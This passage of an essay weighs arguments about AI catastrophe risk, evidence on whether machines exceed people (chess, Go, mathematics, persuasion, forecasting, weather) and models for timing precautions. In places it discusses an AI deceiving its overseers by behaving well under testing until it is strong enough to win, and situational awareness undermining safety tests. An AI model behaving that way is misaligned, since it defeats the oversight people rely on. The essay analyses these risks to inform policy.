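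Agar expects people to learn how to control AI. He distinguishes unsolved problems we should expect to solve from those we should not. In 2015, the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge, and it was reasonable to expect engineers to increase that range. It would not have been reasonable to build cages for dinosaurs in the hope that somebody would invent time travel. Agar puts the control of AI in the first group because he thinks machines will become capable of independent action only gradually. Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, knew a great deal but could not have planned a trip. If a machine that limited developed harmful goals, people would notice and could rewrite its program. He also expects a community of AI systems to restrain any that turn out to be dangerous.

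He was right about batteries, and several electric cars can now travel more than 600 kilometres on one charge. But a battery does not behave differently during a test, whereas Karnofsky worried that a machine with hostile aims would behave well until it was strong enough to win. Correcting clumsy machines would give people little practice at detecting this. AI agents are also much less clumsy than Watson was, and can now carry out programming tasks that last for hours.

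Agar accepts that some risk would remain. He compares it with the risk of a heart attack during a morning run, which most healthy people accept because exercise is good for them. Like proponents of the argument from ignorance, he weighs the danger against the benefits, but he estimates the danger to be lower and the benefits to be greater.

People also disagree about who should have to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor think those who want to restrict AI should, because restrictions limit freedom. Drug regulators, by contrast, require a manufacturer to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. When evidence is missing, the first rule risks leaving something dangerous unrestricted, and the second risks blocking something safe. To choose between them for AI, we still have to judge which mistake would be worse.

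### A few dangerous worlds

The last objection is that people have handled the uncertainty badly, though they are right to reason with probabilities and expected harms. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Froolow (2022) argues that we probably live in a world where the risk from AI is low.

Froolow asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each of six steps was, all of which would have to happen for AI to escape human control and cause a catastrophe. The average answers ranged from 57 per cent, for AI systems becoming powerful enough to disempower humanity, to 97.2 per cent, for people having strong incentives to build them. Multiplying the six averages gives an 18.7 per cent risk of such a catastrophe.

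He then tried to account for how much the answers differed. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied them, and it repeated this 5,000 times. Each result represents a possible world with its own level of risk. In about half of these worlds the risk was below 3 per cent, and in about 5 per cent of them it was 50 per cent or more. Low results are common because no probability can be higher than 100 per cent, so a single low answer keeps the whole product low.

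In a discussion with readers, Froolow illustrated the effect with an example of only two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 3 or 33 per cent.

| Probability of step one | Probability of step two | Risk in that world |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.09% |
| 3% | 33% | 0.99% |
| 33% | 3% | 0.99% |
| 33% | 33% | 10.89% |

The median risk is 0.99 per cent, and three of the four worlds are below 1 per cent. But the average is 3.24 per cent, because the most dangerous world accounts for 84 per cent of the total. The median is the risk we most plausibly face, but when we don't know which world we are in, the probability of a catastrophe is the average. In the worked example about the ceiling, the average risk is also far above the risk in the most likely case.

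Froolow's headline figure of 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme results less influence than an ordinary average does. In the two-step example, the same method would give about 1 per cent. Froolow's figure may be useful as a measure of how distinct worlds are distributed, but it cannot be the overall chance of catastrophe. If 5 per cent of worlds have a risk of at least 50 per cent, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to that chance. A reader made the same objection in the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, with slightly different figures.

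Estimates of the ordinary average of the simulated risks differ. One commenter calculated 9.65 per cent, and Froolow's essay suggests "perhaps around 15%". When a simulation samples each step independently, the average product should equal the product of the six steps' averages, which would be 18.7 per cent. Those six averages may have been geometric too, which would explain why the figures don't match. All three figures are between six and twelve times the headline figure.

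The simulation also assumes that the steps are unrelated, and Froolow admits that the method is very sensitive to this. If both probabilities in the two-step example are always high together or low together, half of the worlds have a risk of 10.89 per cent, and the average risk rises from 3.24 to 5.49 per cent. Other readers pointed out that AI might cause a catastrophe in several ways, and that a model in which six things must all go wrong leaves these out.

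Froolow is mainly interested in what people should do about such an uneven distribution. He compares it with buying a house where the chance of a fire is 10 per cent a year on average. A builder then says that houses wired by a man called Smith have a 50 per cent chance and all others have a 1 per cent chance. The buyer should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell. Similarly, research that reveals whether AI is dangerous could be very valuable. But an insurer who has to set a price before anyone knows who wired the house should still charge for a 10 per cent risk.

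Even if the danger is concentrated in a few possible worlds, we may be able to reduce it. Some differences between dangerous and safer worlds are fixed, such as the theoretical ceiling of intelligence, but others depend on people, such as whether only well-resourced developers with safety teams can build powerful AI. Precautions might make a dangerous world safer by changing the differences that depend on people. Froolow did not think his result made AI risk negligible. He said he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation had a 1.6 per cent chance of killing him.

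## Evidence on how far machines can exceed people

Froolow's house buyer could find out who had done the wiring. The nearest equivalent for superintelligence is to measure machines at tasks that people have long tried hard to do well. A contest can show whether machines have passed the best humans, but how much more improvement is possible is much harder to find out, because there is usually no perfect performer to compare with.

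### Games

Chess has the longest record. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest human rating as 2,882, reached by Magnus Carlsen, and puts the best engines above 3,600. A lead of 718 points means odds of about 62 to 1, so Carlsen at his peak could expect roughly three draws and 97 defeats in 100 games. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing other engines. Garry Kasparov was rated 2,795 when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997. The best human rating has risen by 87 points since then, while the best machine rating has risen by about 800 if Deep Blue was about as strong as Kasparov.

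We can only guess how far the engines are from perfect play. Most experts think chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and the strongest engines already draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. If a perfect player won 5 games in 100 against the best engine and drew the rest, its rating would be only 17 points higher. If it won half the games and drew half, its rating would be 191 points higher. In both cases the engines would be much closer to perfect play than Carlsen is to the engines.

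Handicaps are a more useful measure of the gap, because they show how large a disadvantage better play can overcome. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon won a match 5–1 against the engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight. Programmers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela, for handicap games, and these have beaten many grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. The engines' extra skill therefore seems to be worth roughly a knight, depending on how long the human has to think. Skill cannot overcome every disadvantage, since even a perfect player cannot win with a lone king. People would start any conflict with AI with most of the resources, but outside chess the AI could acquire more.

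In Go, the weaker player can place several stones on the board before the game begins. Top professionals used to say they would need about three stones against a perfect player, or four if their lives depended on it. In January 2018 Ke Jie, one of the world's strongest players, took two stones against Fine Art, a program made by Tencent, and lost. Programs have improved since then, so the old estimate was either about right or too low.

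The best Go programs still fall short of perfect play. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program that normally beats any professional. He used a plan that researchers had found by training a second program to look for weaknesses. The plan was simple and would not work against a perfect player.

People have also improved by learning from machines. Stafford describes research on 125 years of professional chess, which found that the share of players' moves matching an engine's choice rose steadily, and rose faster among players born after about 1980. These players were young enough to learn the game with a strong program at home. The best humans' level of play is therefore not fixed, but their gains have been small compared with the machines'.

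### Mathematics tests with known answers

Chess arguably tells us little about research, because it has fixed rules and a small board. Mathematics is a better guide. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school problems still challenged AI systems in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, the systems were solving problems that Epoch had designed for top human experts.

The hardest of these problems form Tier 4, which Epoch launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. The best AI system at the time solved about 5 per cent. An audit later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026 with 43 problems in Tier 4. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives the leading score at that point as 88 per cent. The Chinese news outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and had then solved the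 last problem that no AI had managed. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* discloses that OpenAI funded the original set, which is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's lead over other companies on this test, but the rise in scores over fourteen months is too large for the funding to explain.

A mathematics test marked against known answers cannot show how far machines exceed people. A perfect score only shows that a machine can solve problems people have already solved. A system slightly better than the best mathematicians and one a thousand times better would both score 100 per cent. A machine can also lose marks for a right answer if the answer key is wrong.

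AI systems' Tier 4 scores rose to the expert level in little more than a year, which is useful evidence against a barrier below that level. But the scores would look the same if AI development were about to stall just above it.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Researchers can get round this limit by using problems that are still open. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures that were popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős and were open in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones as the most interesting and apparently the hardest. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

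There was no answer key, so the systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Each system had one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four systems solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more. One was a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be, and conjectured that in a set of n numbers it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The AI disproved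 this by showing that the largest number can fall below any given fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is large enough.

Every solution of this kind shows that it was possible to go beyond what mathematicians had achieved. Some of these solutions were cheap. GPT-6 Astra solved another of the problems in all six of its attempts, once in five hours for $47. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes earlier results on open problems as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Such results were rare until recently, and Epoch AI reports Bloom's estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

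Mathematicians score zero by construction, because Bloom left out every problem they had already solved, so a score of 3 per cent against zero does not show that the machine is a better mathematician than any person. A fair comparison would need a second set, made up of problems that people solve over the next year, to see how many of them a machine could have solved without help. Bloom also warns that even a famous problem may turn out to need only a small change to a known method. In that case the machine may have succeeded because it tried things that busy people had not got round to.

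The 63 conjectures that remain unsolved are just as hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of them, between two and five each, and solved none. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the original test, and raised the number solved only from two to five. A better system might solve many more. Some conjectures might be beyond any mind, or might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. The results may also understate the machine's ability, since it could find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean.

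The test also doesn't measure skill at choosing questions. Erdős was admired as much for the problems he posed as for those he solved, and Adamczewski and Bloom quote a mathematician who often finds it harder to discover what to prove than to prove it. Nobody has yet measured whether machines are better than people at choosing questions.

### Persuasion

Skill at persuasion gives a person more direct influence over others than skill at mathematics does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 written conversations. In the experiments on opinions, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. The study compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat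 about an unrelated topic.

The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

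| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the individual estimates for the public, tournament or debating groups was above the AI average. The AI also had an advantage in a separate experiment, in which participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

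The AI's lead in changing opinions appears to have come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write about as much as the debaters and at the same pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims predicted persuasive success very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

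These figures also suggest that a machine that persuades by supplying more information will soon reach the limits of its readers' time and attention. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, went with a gain of 4.2 points. If that pattern continued, another gain of the same size would require over 110 claims and almost 6,000 words, which would take most people more than 20 minutes to read. The machine might do better by choosing its arguments more carefully or by returning for many conversations, but these experiments did not test repeated persuasion.

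The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, originally 7.3 points, was too small to detect. The increase in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Even so, a small lasting change in opinion could decide a close election if a machine talked to enough voters.

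Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. They reasoned that trained people are already close to the limit. The experiments count against that reasoning but don't test the prediction itself, because agreeing with a policy isn't acting against one's interest, and giving a few pence to charity barely is. Narayanan and Kapoor also had in mind teams of people with simple software, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had each person work alone and disabled copying and pasting. A team with prepared answers might close much of the gap.

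The tie at equal speed gives their view some support, because it suggests that well-prepared people's arguments are about as good, per word, as those of current AI. But outside an experiment, a machine doesn't have to write at human speed.

### Forecasting

"AI as Normal Technology" also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. That prediction has held so far, though AI has been catching up quickly.

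The forecasting site Metaculus compared AI bots with ten of its professional forecasters in the first months of 2026. It combined the forecasts of the best bots into one team and those of the professionals into another, and scored both on the same 99 questions. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score would mean the professionals did better. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so chance could easily explain the difference. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had clearly lost, with a score of −20.03.

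Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. The best bot competing alone against the professional team scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The bots did better than the professional team on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no questions, but there were too few of each to draw a firm conclusion.

Open competitions have had similar results. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, people took first and second place and an AI made by the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. During the summer cup, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15 per cent chance that a bot would win it, and a 95 per cent chance that one would win some cup before 2030. A single win would prove little, because luck matters a great deal over fifty questions. Partway through the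 summer cup, only two of the ten highest-placed people from the spring were in the top ten again.

ForecastBench, another comparison of AI systems with people, also shows a near tie. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that the median forecast of a group of superforecasters still ranked first, but its lead over the best few AI systems was no longer statistically significant. Lightning Rod sells forecasting AI and had its own model near the top. The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, so this is weaker evidence than Metaculus's direct contest.

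Some researchers had already claimed parity after testing AI on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, finds them inconclusive. An AI that searches the web for background on an old question may come across the answer. In one case, the AI beat the human crowd only after the researchers adjusted its probabilities but not the crowd's.

A tie between people and machines could mean that both are close to the limit set by chance, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, or that the machines are passing the human level on their way up. The benefit of combining forecasts can help show whether there is room to improve. Suppose the evidence justifies a forecast of 70 per cent, and one forecaster says 60 and another 80. Each has an expected Brier score of 0.22, but their average is exactly right and has a better expected score of 0.21. If every forecaster had extracted all the information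 in the evidence, they would all say 70 and averaging would gain nothing. Metaculus's teams of bots seemed to do better than its best single bot, although the difference was within the range of chance. That suggests individual bots have some room to improve, but it does not show how much better than a good team a forecaster could be.

It is therefore too early to say, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* does, that published results are falsifying the prediction about forecasting. The prediction concerns geopolitics, but Metaculus also included questions on other subjects, such as Tesla's car deliveries. In addition, a statistical tie is not a meaningful lead. Astral Codex Ten regards forecasting as a good test of whether the human level is special, and expects a decisive answer within about two years.

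### Life outcomes

Some things may be hard for anyone to predict. The best-known test of how well human lives can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. They had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. They asked 160 teams of researchers to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

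The teams used many kinds of machine learning, and none did well. The best predictions of school grades and material hardship had only about a fifth less squared error than guessing the average for every family. For the other four outcomes, the reduction was about a twentieth. A simple model that used four pieces of information did almost as well as the most sophisticated ones.

The contest compared complicated models with simple ones, so it does not show whether machines were better than experienced social workers. Many different methods hit roughly the same limit, which suggests that the obstacle was in the data rather than the methods. A superintelligence with the same survey answers might have done little better. With other evidence, such as years of a family's messages and bank records, it might have done much better, and so might a person. The challenge is also old by AI standards,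 and a few thousand families give modern methods very little to learn from.

### The limit of weather forecasting

The limit should be easier to find for weather, because physicists have studied how far ahead it can be predicted for more than half a century. They have usually put the limit at about two weeks for detailed forecasts. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge that figure using GraphCast, an AI system that learned to forecast from decades of past weather.

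The researchers ran GraphCast from the best available record of the atmosphere at one moment, compared its forecast for the following days with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting record slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. On average, the adjustments cut the error ten days ahead by 86 per cent. For a smaller sample, they adjusted the starting records using 32 days of weather. Those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33.

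No forecaster could have used this method at the time, because it requires knowing the following weeks' weather. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that starting conditions exist from which a model can follow the real atmosphere for a month. They also argue that they did more than fit a model to known answers, because they could adjust only about 1.6 numbers for every 100 that the forecast had to match.

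The same adjustments helped a second AI weather model, Pangu-Weather, much less. Its error four days ahead fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. If the adjustments had corrected real errors in the record of the atmosphere, they should have helped Pangu-Weather almost as much, even though it has a different design. Many of them must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes, though Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which may also explain some of the difference.

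A more basic objection is that the two-week limit depends on the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances into large ones, and AI weather models do not reproduce this effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this failure to training data that leave out small, fast movements of the air. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and small errors grew slowly. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew quickly, much as in physics-based models, and the forecasts were useful for only 2 days.

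The coarser models forecast better because they learn the average effect of small disturbances without following each one. But if a model lacks the butterfly effect, a month of successful forecasts in that model is poor evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable for a month. Vonich and Hakim answer that their forecasts matched real weather, not another simulation. They think the simplest explanation is that small disturbances affect large weather patterns less than physicists had thought. This is possible, but they gave the model a great deal of help from hindsight, and the two-week limit is still the safer assumption for planning.

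Even this well-studied limit is disputed by a factor of about two, which matters for the argument about superintelligence. Earlier estimates of what machines could do with weather data were much further off. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention a calculation that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but AI systems now rival or beat the best physics-based models after learning from about 40 years. Arguments that a task is impossible often rule out only one method. This one assumed that a forecaster would search the past for a day almost identical to today, which modern systems don't do.

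As Heninger and Johnson argue, chaos still limits what any forecaster can do, and these results don't make it possible for a machine to predict next year's storms. But the results are a reason to be careful about stating exactly where such a limit is.

### What would separate the positions

Machines have surpassed people at chess, Go and short written arguments, so it is hard to defend the view that people are near the ceiling in every skill. This evidence doesn't refute Chollet's version of the near-ceiling view, because he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and a chess engine that has practised on many millions of games could be a very inefficient learner. It also doesn't refute the view that greater intelligence brings little power, since the best chess player in history is a computer program that has no power.

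The tasks are also an unrepresentative sample. Researchers test machines on work that they can score quickly and fairly, and machines also need such scores to practise. Such scores are rarely available for governing a country, running a company for ten years or planning a war. High scores in games and mathematics are therefore a poor guide to those activities, although low scores would have been good evidence that machines were not dangerous. We also cannot add up the results to measure general intelligence, because the gap between machines and people is measured in rating points for one task and in opinions changed for another.

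Some measurements would tell the positions apart much better than another examination with known answers.

| Measurement | Result that would favour a high ceiling or large returns | Result that would favour a low ceiling or small returns |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of geopolitical events, against professional teams with software | AI keeps improving well after it passes them | AI levels off near their score |
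| Persuasion and negotiation at human speed and length | AI wins clearly | AI and trained people tie |
| Unfamiliar games with a limited number of tries | AI learns from far fewer tries than the best people | AI levels off at about the human rate |
| Simulated companies that run for months, some led by AI and some by people with AI advisers | AI's lead grows with the length of the task | The two kinds of company do equally well |

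The forecasting contest is the closest to producing an answer. The unfamiliar games would test Chollet's claim by his own standard, and the simulated companies would test Barak and Edelman's claim. A simulation leaves out much of what makes real businesses unpredictable, so an AI's success in one would be weaker evidence than a failure.

If scores level off, researchers will have to work out whether they have reached the limit of the task or only of one way of building AI. Chalmers's series of shrinking improvements would also make scores level off. The Fragile Families Challenge suggests a way to tell the difference. If systems with very different designs all stop at the same score, and neither more data nor combining their answers helps, the limit probably lies in the task, though a new design that easily beat that score would show that it didn't.

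## How much precaution the argument supports

Governments and AI companies have to choose precautions before most of those measurements exist. Concern about superintelligence can mean anything from reading about it to banning it, and an argument strong enough to justify reading about it may be far too weak to justify a ban.

The subject deserves attention if nobody can rule out a high ceiling and if a machine near that ceiling might be very dangerous. Spending money on research also requires a reason to think that researchers can learn something useful before such machines exist. Compulsory safety tests make sense if inspectors could recognise a dangerous system and stop it. Slower development delays the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, so its supporters have to show that people would make good use of the extra time. Supporters of a ban have the most to show, because they need to argue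 that milder measures would not be enough and that governments could enforce a ban without driving the work into secret laboratories.

### The decision rule

A precaution is worth taking if it reduces the expected cost of a catastrophe by more than the precaution itself costs:

(risk without it − risk with it) × loss in a catastrophe > cost of the precaution

Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and society would pay $1 million to save a life. A research programme costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of catastrophe by one hundredth, for example from 1.47 to about 1.455 per cent. A ten-year halt to AI development costs $20 trillion in lost benefits and would halve the chance. The table applies these illustrative figures to three risk estimates from the worked example.

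| Overall chance of catastrophe | Value of the research (cost: $10 billion) | Value of the halt (cost: $20 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47%, the original estimate | $1.2 trillion | $59 trillion |
| 0.37%, for someone 80% sure that extra intelligence adds no danger | $300 billion | $15 trillion |
| 0.1%, for someone certain that it adds none | $80 billion | $4 trillion |

The research is worth doing in every row, so people who disagree about the ceiling can still agree on it. The halt is worth doing only in the first row. It becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds 0.5 per cent, and nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to be sure whether it does.

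The assumption that a halt would halve the risk matters as much as the risk itself. If developers resumed after ten years with the same methods and no better safeguards, they would have postponed the danger without reducing it.

### Benefits and the cost of delay

The main drawback of a halt is that it postpones benefits, which, like the harms, could be greater if the ceiling is high. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

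In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. A failed one would kill everybody at once. If the chance of failure is x, going ahead increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below 97 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

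People can also wait for the risk to fall. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces it by a fixed fraction each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The best time to launch, in years from now, is then:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk if developers launch today, and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

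| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of its value a year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. Long delays are best when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate.

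A person's credence in a high ceiling does not affect the outcome of this comparison. If the ceiling is low, nobody can build a machine that cures ageing or one that kills everyone, so it matters little when developers try. Lowering that credence from 50 to 5 per cent divides both the expected benefit and the expected harm by ten, so the better choice stays the same. The relevant risk is therefore the chance of catastrophe if AI becomes that capable. In the worked example, that was 40 per cent for a far ceiling, much higher than the overall 1.47 per cent. With a 40 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about seven years.

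The ceiling matters again when the benefits and harms come from different levels of AI. If machines near the human level could cure most diseases, people could stop there and give up little. Bostrom agrees that such a medical breakthrough would make a longer delay worthwhile, though he expects clinical trials to slow the breakthrough down. Some harms of precaution also arise wherever the ceiling is, such as losing useful software because of a badly written rule.

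### What cannot be undone

The usual reply to Bostrom is that extinction is irreversible, whereas humanity can still build superintelligence after waiting too long. But the delay is just as final for people who die during it, so the strength of this reply depends on whose losses count.

Bostrom's model counts only people alive today, and he leaves future generations to later work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this omission reckless. He points out that Bostrom himself once put the value of reducing extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point at more than a hundred million lives.

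The reduction in risk needed to justify a delay depends greatly on whether future generations count. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a ten-year delay would take away one part in 100,000 of its future, so waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by just 0.001 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 22 per cent of the people now alive would die in those ten years. If only they count, a risk that started at 40 per cent would have to fall below 24 per cent to make up for those deaths.

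Waiting is also risky for humanity as a whole, because dangers such as war and pandemics continue. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these dangers against the risk of launching a superintelligence and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

Haggstrom also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He expects the average person to reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does allow for caution, using a curve from health economics on which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. In the simple choice between launching and never launching, the curve makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. But this lowers the acceptable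 risk only from 97 to 93 per cent, still far above the 1 per cent that Haggstrom expects people to reject. If Haggstrom is right, people presumably care about things other than the length of their own lives, such as their children and whether the world goes on without them.

Haggstrom's strongest objection is that a company that launched a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone without their consent, whereas a patient chooses whether to have an operation. He thinks developers should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A calculation of life expectancy can't settle who has the right to make that decision, and Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

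Delay can be irreversible for society too. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban, especially under a worldwide agreement that leaves nowhere for development to continue. He also warns that a pause might move the work to less careful developers, or let computer hardware improve so much that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A company that uses its lead to take extra care is less likely to cause these problems, because its pause ends when a rival catches up.

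He expects a pause to be safest late in development, when researchers can study the actual machine before releasing it widely. In his models, the best course is therefore often to move quickly until such a machine exists, then pause for months or a few years. This depends on developers keeping control of the machine during the pause and being willing to stop, which a close race would make difficult.

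### Waiting to learn more about the ceiling

Delaying a precaution can be sensible if new information may show that it is unnecessary. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the ceiling is high, a high ceiling would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution would prevent that loss but cause a loss of 5 itself. Taking the precaution now means a loss of 5, while ignoring the danger means an expected loss of 10. If people could first find out how high the ceiling was, they would need the precaution only one time in ten, for an expected loss of 0.5. The information would reduce the expected loss by 4.5 compared with taking the precaution now, but only if it arrived before the harm.

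| Chance that the warning comes too late | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 5.25 |
| 100% | 10 |

Waiting is better than acting now if the chance of a late warning is below about 47 per cent. If the precaution cost 1 instead of 5, that threshold would fall to 9 per cent. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when the precaution is more expensive.

Waiting for information about the ceiling is awkward because tests can measure only existing systems. People would discover a low ceiling safely, because progress would stop, but they would discover a high one by building more and more capable machines, and only a superintelligence would be conclusive proof. Waiting loses much of its value if the warning comes only when AI is already close to a dangerous level.

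Developers can recover some of that value by advancing in stages and testing at each one. In one of Bostrom's models, they initially consider it equally likely that a new system has a 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the average risk is 50 per cent. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. Passing one test lowers the estimated risk to about 20 per cent, and failing raises it to about 80. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results instead of a launch date fixed in advance.

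*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives another reason early caution can be wasteful. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares looking for signs of danger in them to studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers have learned far more from current models. So as AI approaches the ceiling, researchers learn more about how to control it as well as what it can do.

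These benefits depend on the tests giving accurate results. Haggstrom points to growing evidence that AI systems are becoming aware of their situation, which would make the deception Karnofsky feared easier. The tests would also be useless if a company launched its system regardless of the results.

### Other uses of attention

A precaution can be worth taking without being the best use of time or money. Dan Weld agreed with the Capability Caution Principle but told Conn that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about people losing their jobs, and about terrorists programming an AI system to kill, than about a machine deciding on its own to kill people.

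Some precautions help with both kinds of problem. Limiting which computers an AI agent can reach would reduce both the harm a terrorist could do with it and the harm it could do on its own. Weld's point is stronger for unemployment, since research on controlling a superintelligence doesn't help people who have lost their jobs.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) also argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their limited time on more urgent harms. It relies on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, even at the level of an ordinary technician. That claim is out of date. Fourteen months later, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main reason for a drastic acceleration in progress. Since Brookings accepts that protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches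 general intelligence, its argument now supports giving those measures a higher priority.

Even if the danger is real, working on it takes resources away from other problems. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding replies to Lukas Gloor, who argues that altruists can do the most good by focusing on AI and that high stakes justify preparing early. Vinding agrees that people should prepare for high-stakes outcomes, but he wants a clearer idea of what they would be and how likely they are. He would also like more research on what to prioritise, including dangers nobody has thought of yet.

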